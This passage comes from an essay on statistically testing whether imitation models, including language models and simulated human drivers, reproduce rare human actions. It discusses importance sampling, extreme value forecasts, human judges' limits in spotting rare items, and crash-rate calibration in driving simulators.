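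The evidence is weaker for rarer events. The naive estimates came from 10,000 samples per request, and the comparison left out requests with no harmful replies in those samples. One published estimate is 5 in a trillion, and confirming it to within 10% by naive sampling would take about 20 trillion replies. One of 25 rewordings of the same request had an estimated probability of 1.5 in 1,000. If an imitator's rare actions are equally sensitive to wording, a precise Q for one context is of little use for estimating Q in a similar one.

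Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events against reliable reference values. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, and used the copy as the proposal. In one set of tests, the event was a given token appearing anywhere in a passage. When the probability of that event was between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, including training. With 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million typically fell within a factor of 16 of the true value. This precision is enough to support a likelihood ratio of 1,000, but not one of 2.

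Their reference values came from a simpler method that works for any event defined as one token appearing. The tester samples ordinary passages and, for each one, adds up the probabilities the model assigns to the token at every step until it appears. On average, this total equals the probability that the token appears at least once. Every passage contributes to the estimate, even if none contains the token. The standard errors were about 1% for the rarest events. The same calculation would work for a driving model that gives a probability for its hardest braking setting at every step.

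### Forecasting the highest probability among many contexts

A tester may have 1,000 contexts in which to measure Q, while the deployed imitator will run in a million. *Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that predicts values beyond the largest observed. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent values, suitably rescaled, tends toward one of three standard shapes. If the tester knows which shape applies, they can use the highest values in a small sample to estimate how the maximum should grow in a larger one.

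*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* applies this to the probability p that a query produces an unwanted behavior. It converts each p to a score, −log(−log p), and assumes that the highest scores follow the Gumbel shape. The logarithm of the share of queries above a score then falls in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

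Suppose the behavior has a probability of at least one in a million in the top 1% of contexts, and at least one in 10,000 in the top 0.1%. In this model, each tenfold increase in the number of contexts multiplies −log p by the same factor, which is two thirds in this example. The forecast for the highest probability is about 1 in 460 among 10,000 contexts, and 1 in 60 among 100,000.

The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of up to 500,000. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores.

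| Forecast | Gumbel method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, although 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Errors were much smaller on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, where forecasts of the highest probability had an average error of 0.06.

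The forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which would no longer hold if new kinds of users arrived. They also assume that the tail has the Gumbel shape and that the ten highest scores lie far enough into the tail to show it. The researchers support the Gumbel assumption by analogy with how a language model's loss falls during training, but they don't prove it.

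Angell and colleagues made a similar prediction from their own estimates. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random and used their estimates for 30% of them to predict the highest risks among the rest. The predictions worked well, but each original request had 25 versions, so most requests in the second group shared an original with requests in the first. This made the prediction easier than it would be for entirely new requests.

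A tester could measure an imitator's probability of sending a blank message in 1,000 recorded contexts and use those values to forecast the highest probability among a million contexts. The same forecast for people would require the human probability P in each context, which a record with only one action per context can't provide.

### Using the results in a fidelity test

For a named event, these methods estimate Q more precisely than counting the imitator's actions does, but the estimate can still be wrong if the program that recognizes the event makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000 as unreadable. If the imitator's true probability of writing an unreadable message is one in a million, even perfect importance sampling would give an estimate about 100 times too high. The tester should read a sample of the flagged actions, chosen with probability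 proportional to their importance weights so that the sample represents what the imitator would produce.

The tester can also use such a sample to find spurious actions. The tester starts with a broad event, such as a high discriminator score, builds a proposal that makes the event common, and looks at what the imitator does when it occurs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* warns that a search for bad behavior can turn up examples too rare ever to matter. With importance weights, the tester can estimate Q for each kind of action found and keep only the likelier ones. People can then judge whether anyone would act that way, and the tester can count the same actions in fresh human data.

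That count determines how precisely the tester can estimate the likelihood ratio, Q/P. Even if importance sampling shows that Q is one in a million to within 1%, a single occurrence in a million human observations leaves Q/P anywhere from about 0.2 to 20.

With ten human occurrences, the relative standard error of the count is about 32%. Estimating Q to within 10% raises the error of the ratio only to about 33%, so a more precise Q would barely reduce it. Reducing it much further would require more human observations.

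## Human judges as detectors of implausible actions

A count of zero can't show whether people take an action once in a billion times or never. A person may be able to tell by thinking about why anyone would do it. For example, most people would be confident, without consulting a record of customer chats, that no customer responds to a refused refund by reciting the alphabet backward.

Judges' knowledge of how people behave comes partly from experience, which works like a sample. If 20 support agents have each handled 50,000 chats, they have seen a million between them. If they remembered every chat perfectly and none had ever seen a particular response, the rule of three would put its rate below three in a million. The rest of the judges' knowledge comes from understanding people's motives, which may let them reject actions that no practical sample could rule out. This part is harder to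 check, because the tester would need the true frequencies to know whether the judges were right.

### Combining ratings with the imitator's probabilities

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) combines judges' knowledge of P with what the tester can compute about Q. Its score, HUSE, approximates the error rate of the best possible discriminator. That discriminator only compares P(a) with Q(a), so the best classifier given just those two numbers does as well as the best one given the whole action.

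The same is true of any one-to-one transformation of the two numbers. The tester therefore doesn't need P itself, only a measure that rises steadily with it. Hashimoto and colleagues use ratings of how typical a sentence is:

1. Collect 100 human sentences and 100 from the imitator.
2. Ask 20 crowdworkers to rate each sentence from 0 ("invalid") to 5 ("very typical"), and average the ratings.
3. Calculate log Q for each sentence and divide it by the sentence's length.
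4. Treat the two numbers as a point on a graph, and guess each sentence's source from the 16 nearest other points.
5. Double the error rate to get HUSE.

A score of 1 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 0 means it is always right. On Reddit comments, the average rating correlated at 0.92 with the log of a sentence's frequency, which is the main evidence that ratings can stand in for log P.

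The table compares HUSE with the score from ratings alone.

| Task | Temperature | Ratings alone | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Headlines for news stories | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Headlines for news stories | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Replies to Reddit comments | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Replies to Reddit comments | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Story endings | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

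Lowering the temperature made the model's headlines look almost human to judges, but it also made them much easier to distinguish from human headlines. At 1.0, the model wrote obvious nonsense, such as a headline about vaccines that "were effective against go-it-alone". At 0.7, most of its headlines looked fine, but it gave almost no probability to many that people write, such as "NFL's Bills shake up front office". Judges can't notice these missing headlines by reading the model's output. A tester who relied on ratings alone would therefore choose the lower temperature and lose much of the model's coverage of rare headlines.

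HUSE can show that an imitator is far from human but not that it is close. Its classifier can't make fewer errors than the best possible one, apart from sampling error, so the total variation distance is at least 1 − HUSE. For headlines generated at temperature 0.7, this lower bound is about 0.74. A high score could mean that the imitator is good or that the ratings missed the difference. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that HUSE exceeds the ideal score by at most 2(1 − 2^−I), where I is the information, in bits, that the exact P and Q would add about the best classifier's guess. If I were 0.1, the excess could be up to 0.13, but calculating I requires P.

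The score is also too coarse to detect rare errors. If one in 10,000 of an imitator's actions is spurious, a sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of containing one. Even with unlimited ratings, those actions would lower the score by only 0.0001.

### Ratings of very rare actions

Hashimoto and colleagues measured the correlation of 0.92 on sentences that appeared in the Reddit data, since a sentence that never appears has no frequency to compare with its rating. They had also removed profanity, words outside the 10,000 most common, and comments with fewer than ten upvotes. A high correlation across a wide range of frequencies still leaves large errors for individual sentences. If the frequencies had a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, a prediction from the rating would typically be off by a factor of about four.

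The scale has too few levels to distinguish degrees of rarity. Its second-lowest option, "rare", is for a response that is correct in some context but would surprise the rater. Raters could give that rating both to an action with a probability of one in 10,000 and to one with a probability of one in a billion, a 100,000-fold difference.

The lowest option, "invalid", covers sentences that are ungrammatical or factually wrong, but people often write such sentences. A real customer's garbled message could therefore get the same rating as a string of tokens that nobody would ever send, even though the test is meant to tell them apart.

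Fluent spurious actions cause the opposite error. Suppose people threaten to sue in 10,000 different ways, and an imitator always uses the same one. A judge would see only an ordinary threat. Judges are therefore more likely to catch an imitator that sends nonsense than one that repeats a sensible phrase far too often.

### Mostly false alarms

Suppose one in every 10,000 imitator actions is spurious. Judges who catch every spurious action but wrongly flag 5% of the rest would make about 500 false flags for each correct one.

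Collecting those flags is expensive too. A sample needs about 30,000 imitator actions to have a 95% chance of including at least one spurious action. At the rate Hashimoto and colleagues paid, a dollar for 25 ratings, having 20 people rate each action would cost $24,000.

Requiring several judges to agree removes many false flags if their errors are independent. With two judges, the false-flag rate falls from 5% to 0.25%, and about one joint flag in 26 is correct. With three judges, nearly half of joint flags are correct. But judges share ideas about what people do, so they will all make some of the same errors. If one in 1,000 genuine actions looks impossible to everyone, even a panel of 100 judges will make about ten false flags for every correct one.

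The tester could instead compare how often judges flag human and imitator actions, without relying on any single flag to be correct. If judges flag 5% of human actions, they would flag 5.0095% of the imitator's. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 65 million actions from each source.

### Why people miss rare targets

We also can't expect judges to catch every implausible action. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched images similar to airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The problem may be worse for rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those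 that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff argued that many such misses occur because people press "absent" so often that they sometimes press it by mistake after seeing the target. Their observers searched for tools among other objects. Those who couldn't correct a response missed 10% of tools when half the images had one and 31% when 2% did. Those who could correct their previous response missed 4% and 10% respectively, and the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Each group had only ten people.

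Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect explained errors in radiology, where readers work more slowly. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar pattern among radiologists. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, which brought the share of cases with cancer to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the first, where they thought the patients were real.

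*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change reliably. The average shift was large, though smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which may reflect publication bias. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1%.

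Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), people reviewed research proposals and rejected those they judged unethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, reviewers rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In a simpler task, people began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rare, even when the researchers paid them to stay consistent.

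Caruso and colleagues describe work by Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) that traced the difference to feedback. People who learned after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to report rare items, while those who got no feedback became more willing to report them. A tester usually can't give feedback because nobody knows which actions are spurious. Judging an action's plausibility is also more like reviewing proposals than looking for a hammer. I therefore expect judges who read thousands of ordinary actions to start flagging merely unusual ones, although Fleck and Mitroff's observers missed rare targets even without feedback.

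### How well people recognize AI output

Most people are poor at picking out machine-generated items, even when half the items come from a machine. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of people judging AI-generated content. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance, and accuracy ranged from 28% to 67%. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments of news text and rated human and machine writing almost identically. After about 30 items, accuracy fell and participants increasingly answered "fake".

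Judges' experience with language models makes a large difference to how well they detect AI writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested judges on English nonfiction articles, half of them written by AI. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one of 300 articles.

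That result doesn't solve the base-rate problem. The majority vote flagged none of the 150 human articles, but by the rule of three, its false-flag rate could still be as high as 2%. At that rate, if one action in 10,000 were spurious, only about one flag in 200 would be correct. Individually, the five experts wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 12% of human articles.

The experts' skill also came largely from knowing Q. They recognized formulaic sentence structures and words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". These habits are common, so recognizing them gives little information about rare actions. The skill also doesn't always transfer to new models. One expert caught at least 87% of articles from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 17% from o1-pro, partly because the expert took informality as a sign of a human author.

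Judges can pick an imitator as the human more often than they pick the real person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), 284 participants played 1,023 games in which an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its prompt told it to act as an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that persona.

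Interrogators chose the model as the human in 73% of games, which is a pass by the usual standard but also shows that the model did not behave like the human participants. If P and Q had been equal, interrogators would have chosen the model about half the time. Reversing every verdict would have identified the model correctly in 73% of games. The interrogators were comparing each witness with their idea of a person, and the model fit that idea better than real people did.

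Studies of games and driving have similar limits. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), evaluators watched pairs of videos and chose the one that looked more human. Human players won 74% of their comparisons, the best artificial agent won 71%, and an agent trained by plain behavior cloning won 43%. Each evaluator answered only about 17 questions. In *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a driver in a simulator went straight through a junction while another car turned left across it, then guessed whether a person or a model had controlled the other car. The researchers concluded that their model was close to human. Testing one kind of encounter can support that conclusion for ordinary turns, but it provides almost no evidence about emergencies.

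### Designing a better test

A tester can make judging far more efficient by choosing which actions to show. Suppose one in 10,000 of the imitator's actions is spurious, and a discriminator or importance sampling identifies a suspicious class of messages, such as those with few readable words. If this class makes up 0.1% of the imitator's actions and contains all of the spurious ones, one in ten messages in it is spurious. If judges catch every spurious message in the class and wrongly flag 5% of the others, 69% of their flags are right.

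However, genuine messages in this class are also odd, and judges might wrongly flag 30% of them. Only 27% of flags would then be right. The tester should therefore mix in human messages from the same class, without labels, to measure how often judges flag real ones. The tester can also plant messages that are known to be spurious, much as Evans and colleagues planted mammograms, to measure how many the judges catch. The spurious share of the imitator's messages in the class is then about

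(flag rate for imitator − flag rate for humans) / (catch rate − flag rate for humans)

If judges flag 36% of the imitator's messages and 30% of the human ones, and catch 90% of the planted ones, the estimated share is (0.36 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 10%. Multiplying by the class's Q-probability of 0.001 gives a probability of one in 10,000. With 1,000 messages from each source, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 3% to 17%, if the catch rate is exact. That sample is large enough to detect an error that would otherwise take 65 million actions from each source to detect.

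This estimate leaves out spurious actions outside the class. It also assumes that the planted messages are as easy to recognize as the imitator's own, so a tester who plants only random characters will probably overestimate the catch rate. A record of a million human actions would contain only about 1,000 genuine messages from a class this rare.

The planted messages also allow judges to receive feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of attempts to help people find rare targets. Only adding short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. That increase matters less here because the false-flag rate can be measured on the human messages, provided that judges see them under the same conditions. Judges should also work in short batches and be able to correct a mistaken response.

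The best judges for this task are people who know the behavior well, such as experienced support agents. They may know that customers sometimes paste in a shopping list or let a toddler type. Several agents should judge each message independently, because one person's experience may be unusual.

The question judges are asked also matters, because "Did a machine write this?" encourages them to look for familiar signs of AI. It would be better to ask how many customers in a thousand would send such a message in that situation. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) explains why numbers with a shared meaning are preferable to ratings. One judge may treat the step from 1 to 2 as larger than the step from 2 to 3, and another may use only the top of the scale, so the system people like less can get the higher average rating.

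Ethayarajh and Jurafsky asked judges to estimate their own probability of preferring one story-writing system to another. Those estimates recovered all five expected preferences, while five-point ratings recovered two. This is encouraging for probability questions in general, but the judges were estimating their own preferences, not how often other people do something rare.

The estimate can depend on how the tester combines the judges' answers. If 19 judges answer zero and one answers 20 in a thousand, the mean is one in a thousand and the median is zero. The one judge may have misunderstood the question or may be the only one who has seen the behavior, so the tester should ask that judge for an example before discarding the answer.

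A scale of "in a thousand" is too coarse for rarer actions, and few people have a reliable sense of one in 100,000. The tester can give judges reference points by showing them actions with rates of about one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 in a large human record, then asking where a new action falls. The tester can also mix in unlabeled actions with known rates to measure how far off the judges' estimates tend to be. For actions too rare to measure from the record, the tester has to assume that the judges' errors follow the same pattern.

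## Using outside records and tail assumptions, with human driving as the case

Driving is one of the few activities for which outside records of a rare human outcome already exist. Developers train imitators of human drivers on ordinary traffic, which contains almost no crashes, while the police log crashes separately. A tester can run the imitator for millions of simulated miles and compare its crash rate with a human rate based on the police records.

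Even with perfect records, the comparison can miss errors in simulated drivers' actions. A crash results from several people's actions, so these errors can cancel. If simulated drivers cut in twice as often as real ones, but the drivers behind them brake sooner, the crash rate could still be right. Real police records also omit minor crashes that nobody reported, whereas a simulator can count every contact between vehicles.

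### NeuralNDE and its crash rate

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, built a simulator called NeuralNDE for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Its neural network learned from real vehicle paths recorded by roadside sensors. Every 0.4 seconds, the network predicts a distribution over all the vehicles' next positions from their recent movements, and the simulator moves the vehicles to positions sampled from that distribution. In about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout.

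The network alone crashed far too often, because it had seen very few dangerous situations in training. Yan and colleagues therefore added a correction. When the sampled movements would make two vehicles collide in the next step, the simulator lets the crash happen with a certain *acceptance probability*. Otherwise, a second network changes the movements to keep the vehicles apart. The researchers set the acceptance probability in two stages:

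1. They used one probability for all crashes, ran the simulator, and multiplied the probability by the real crash rate divided by the simulated one. They repeated this until the rates agreed.
2. They gave each type of crash, such as rear-end or sideswipe, its own probability, so that the mix of types also matched police records.

If the simulator crashes five times too often with an acceptance probability of 0.01, the next value to try is 0.002. This procedure would bring almost any model that crashes too often down to the recorded rate, however badly it drives. The agreement on crash rate and crash type therefore results from fitting and provides almost no evidence that the network learned how often people drive dangerously. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the correction as spanning several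 orders of magnitude.

Some of NeuralNDE's other comparisons, such as crash severity, are closer to independent checks. Yan and colleagues estimated severity from each vehicle's change in speed on impact. The acceptance probability depends on the type of crash but not on speed, so the learned network largely determines how severe crashes of each type are. However, some types are usually more severe than others, so fitting the mix of types also helps to match severity.

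The researchers also compared near misses, using the distance between vehicles and the *post-encroachment time*, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. Both distributions closely matched the real ones, though the calibration targeted neither. But the distance comparison included every gap under 10 meters, so it also tested a good deal of ordinary driving, since vehicles waiting to enter a roundabout are often that close.

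A stricter check would look only at the closest near misses. The correction acts in the last 0.4 seconds before a collision. If the acceptance probability were one in 1,000, the simulator would prevent 999 collisions for each one it allowed. Real drivers usually react earlier, so too many gaps of a few centimeters would suggest that the network gets into danger more often than people do.

### Rescaling the probabilities of human errors

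In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues, several of whom helped develop NeuralNDE, published *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, a framework for testing self-driving cars. It adjusts the causes of crashes instead of accepting or rejecting the crashes themselves. At each moment, a simulated driver has some probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The framework groups errors using a US survey of crash causes, which attributed 41% of crashes to recognition errors, 33% to decision errors, 11% to performance errors and 7% to sleep-related factors.

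The calibration multiplies the probability of each error i by a factor I(i). It predicts the frequency of crash type k as

predicted frequency of k = Σ A(k, i) · I(i), over all errors i

where A(k, i) is the amount that error i currently contributes to crashes of type k. A program chooses the factors that bring these predictions closest to the recorded frequencies, keeping each factor between 0.5 and 2. The researchers then run the simulation again and repeat the adjustment.

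The formula assumes that the crash rate from each error is proportional to the error's probability, which Liu and colleagues say "holds only locally". For example, if a type of crash happens only when two drivers make mistakes at once, doubling the probability of each mistake quadruples the crash rate. Repeating the simulation corrects for this, at least in the totals.

Repetition does not help when two errors cause the same types of crash in the same proportions, because many combinations of their probabilities fit the records equally well. If a self-driving car handles one of those errors better than the other, its estimated crash rate will depend on which combination the calibration produced.

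*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.93 simulated crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and takes this as confirmation that the simulation is realistic. I would treat the match as mostly a result of calibration, because the simulation was calibrated to the frequency of each crash type, and those frequencies add up to the overall rate. The simulation also reproduced how crashes are distributed among road layouts. This may be closer to a test, because the calibration in Part I does not mention road layout.

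The choice of record also matters, because an imitator calibrated to the wrong roads could match its target exactly and still be wrong by a large factor. The simulated roads are those of Mcity, a test track with intersections and roundabouts, while the rate of 3.00 crashes per million miles is for Michigan. The recorded rate at the Ann Arbor roundabout is equivalent to about 195 crashes per million miles, 65 times the Michigan rate.

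How much this matters depends on how close the car's crash rate is to the human rate. Liu and colleagues used the simulation to test Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, and estimated about 3,000 crashes per million miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware would probably still look much worse than a human driver if the simulated drivers made dangerous mistakes several times too often. For a car about as safe as a person, an error of that size could change which one appears safer. Liu and colleagues say that reproducing human driving over long periods remains a significant challenge.

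### Accelerated tests in simulated traffic

The Autoware test used importance sampling to make dangerous situations more common. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) developed the method on simulated highways in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. At each step, for every possible maneuver by a nearby vehicle, their program multiplies the probability that a human driver would make the maneuver by the probability that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. The program adds up these products for each vehicle, picks the vehicle with the highest total, and makes its dangerous maneuvers more likely. The other vehicles behave normally, and a weight corrects the final crash rate for the changed probabilities.

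The program altered less than 2% of nearby vehicles' maneuvers, but for one simulated car it cut the number of 400-meter tests needed for a given precision from 44 million to 87,000, a factor of about 500. For another car, the factor was about 6,000.

Feng and colleagues prove that the estimates are unbiased, but only relative to their simulated human drivers. If those drivers cut in dangerously half as often as real people, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be about half what it should be, however many tests the program runs. The simulated drivers also could not brake harder than 4 m/s², much gentler than an emergency stop, and reweighting can't restore human actions to which the simulation gives zero probability.

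Small errors in common behavior can also grow during a simulation. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, built tables of human driving behavior from about 8,200 hours of data. Slight inaccuracies in the tables accumulated at each step, so the simulated traffic drifted away from real traffic. The team adjusted the tables until the long-run distribution of vehicle states matched the real one. This makes the simulation more useful, but that match can no longer serve as an independent test because the tables were fitted to produce it.

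### Fitting a tail to ordinary driving

A tester may be able to predict the crash rate without calibrating on crash records. This requires an assumption about how quickly actions become rarer as they become more extreme. The records then provide an independent test of that assumption.

Chen, Huang and colleagues trained a network to predict the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead. They then measured how far the actual acceleration was from the predicted mean, in units of the predicted standard deviation. Many driving models assume that these deviations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). On average across their datasets, deviations of more than five standard deviations were about 71,000 times as common as the Gaussian predicted.

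In place of the Gaussian, they propose a *shifted power law*. The probability of a deviation larger than s is

(1 + s/a)^(1/k)

where a sets the scale and k is a negative number that determines how slowly the tail falls. They fitted this formula to ordinary driving on German highways and used it in a traffic simulation. The simulated drivers crashed 3.1 times per million miles, compared with about 2 in real life, with no correction afterward. With the Gaussian, there were no crashes in 35.3 million miles, when about 70 would be expected at the real rate.

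The results are strong evidence against the Gaussian but weaker evidence for the power law than they appear. Judging by the reported test statistic, the rate of 3.1 crashes per million miles comes from only about four crashes in 1.3 million simulated miles. The 95% interval would then be about 0.9 to 8 crashes per million miles.

The network's predictions may also partly explain the Gaussian's failure. If the comparison was with a standard Gaussian, a ratio of 71,000 means that about 4% of accelerations were more than five predicted standard deviations from the mean. No distribution can have more than 4% of its probability beyond five of its own standard deviations from its mean, and almost none comes close to this limit. The predicted standard deviations were therefore probably too small in at least some of the datasets.

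A power law also has no upper limit, so a tail fitted to supply missing human actions can add spurious ones instead. With a = 5 and k = −0.21, which is typical of their fits, a deviation of more than 50 standard deviations has a probability of about one in 90,000. If the standard deviation were 0.2 m/s², this would be a change in acceleration of 10 m/s², roughly the most ordinary tires can deliver. A simulated driver making five choices a second would attempt a change that large about every five hours unless the simulator prevented it.

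In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) made a more independent comparison at five intersections in Leeds, England. Their simulated drivers came from a commercial model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. The researchers matched the amount of traffic at each intersection but did not calibrate the drivers' behavior to that intersection.

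They used extreme value theory to extrapolate from near misses to crashes, an approach that *NsBM-GAT* (2025) traces back to Songchitruksa and Tarko. The *time to collision* is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction, so it is zero in a crash. Liu, Prato and Markkula fitted a tail to all encounters in which this time fell below a threshold u, usually between one and two seconds. The estimated chance that such an encounter ends in a crash is

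(1 + ξ · u/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ is the scale of the fitted tail and ξ its shape. The table gives the results for four of the intersections, in crashes per year. Each simulation covered five separate hours.

| Intersection | Police records (95% interval) | Crashes counted in simulation | Tail fitted to each hour, then averaged | Tail fitted to all five hours together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.00 (0.21 to 2.92) | 0 | 1.79 | 0.01 |
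| C | 0.67 (0.08 to 2.41) | 1,752 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| D | 2.67 (1.15 to 5.25) | 47,304 | 4.25 | 2.11 |
| E | 0.33 (0.01 to 1.86) | 0 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

Counting simulated crashes did not give useful predictions of real ones. The figure of 1,752 comes from one crash in five hours, and the figure of 47,304 comes from 27 crashes in the same time. The predictions of zero are also uninformative, because even a perfect simulator would almost never produce a crash in five hours. Extrapolating from near misses gave far more reasonable numbers. When the researchers fitted each hour separately, all five predictions fell within the intervals from police records.

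Those intervals are so wide, however, that all five predictions would have fallen inside them even if every intersection had been guessed to have 1.5 crashes a year. Fitting the five hours together used more data at once, but only three of the five predictions then fell within the intervals.

The fit for intersection C shows how sensitive such estimates can be to the shape parameter ξ. The fitted ξ was −0.33, and a negative shape means that the tail ends at a finite point. Here it ended at a time to collision of 0.23 seconds, so the fit gave a crash zero probability. If ξ had been −0.25, with the same threshold and scale, about one in 7,600 of the encounters below the threshold would have ended in a crash.

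A tester can check a fitted tail by leaving the most extreme observations out of the fit. For example, the tester could fit the tail to encounters with times above half a second, then compare the predicted number of shorter times with the actual number. Repeating the fit with different thresholds shows how much the result depends on the threshold. Both checks cover only the part of the tail where there are data.

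### Building rare outcomes from commoner steps

Another approach is to divide a rare event into steps common enough to measure. *Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation* (Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues, 2024) does this for rear-end crashes, building them from steps such as looking away from the road, following too closely and braking too gently.

Suppose a driver is looking away in one of every 20 moments, and the car ahead brakes sharply in one of every 50,000. If the two are independent, both happen in one of every million moments. Seeing them happen together ten times would take about ten million moments of driving, but seeing ten cases of sharp braking would take only about 500,000. Assuming independence therefore cuts the required data to a twentieth.

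This method fails if the steps are related, as with the software versions that failed together. Drivers may avoid looking away when they are close to the car in front, which would make the estimate too high. Or tiredness may make them both look away and follow too closely, which would make the estimate too low.

The tester can look for such links in a milder version of the event. If the car ahead brakes gently in one of every 500 moments, looking away should coincide with gentle braking once in every 10,000 moments if the two are unrelated, which is often enough to count. A match would not prove that the same holds for sharp braking, but a clear mismatch would be a warning.

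Crash records can provide a further check on the combined model, but they can have selection bias. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, the study by Bärgman and colleagues also showed that it is important to consider this bias when using crash data for validation. If a dataset includes only severe crashes, for example, a correct model of all crashes will appear to produce too many mild ones.

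### Broad classes and prior knowledge

The simplest way to get more out of scarce data is to count a broader class of events. If a record contains 100 crashes, the standard error of the total crash rate is about 10% of that rate. For a type of crash that appears only four times, the standard error is about 50% of its rate. Most driving studies therefore start with the total crash rate.

An imitator can match the total rate of a class of actions, such as crashes, and still get the rates of different kinds within it wrong. A tester can check for this by dividing the class by a feature that wasn't used in calibration, as in NeuralNDE's comparison of crash severity. The tester can also calibrate the imitator on crashes from one city or period and have it predict crashes in another. That would be a much better test than matching the original crashes more closely.

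Prior knowledge can fill gaps where ordinary data has too few examples. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts with a generator trained on ordinary driving, then steers it using reconstructed crashes and US statistics on crash types. The simulated drivers usually slowed down before impact, as people do, while vehicles in two competing methods mostly kept accelerating into the collision.

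The method took the crash-type statistics as input, so its match to them is again largely the result of fitting. It is also designed to show how crashes unfold, not how often they happen. A tester could check the behavior before impact by comparing it with reconstructed crashes that were not used to steer the generator.

Prior knowledge can be wrong in ways that the data will not correct. Statistics from one country may not apply in another, and a rule that drivers never do something may exist only because nobody has recorded them doing it. Prior knowledge is safest when it comes from physics, such as a limit on how hard a car can brake. If it concerns human behavior, the tester should repeat the analysis with other plausible assumptions and report how much the result changes.

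### The case for tail assumptions and the main objection

The best argument for these assumptions is that without them, a tester usually knows almost nothing about individual actions missing from the human record. With them, the tester can use the common part of the record as evidence about the rare part, and in driving there are good reasons to expect the two to be connected. A crash and a near miss can begin in the same way and differ by a fraction of a second. The assumptions can also produce wrong predictions, as when the Gaussian predicted no crashes in 35 million miles.

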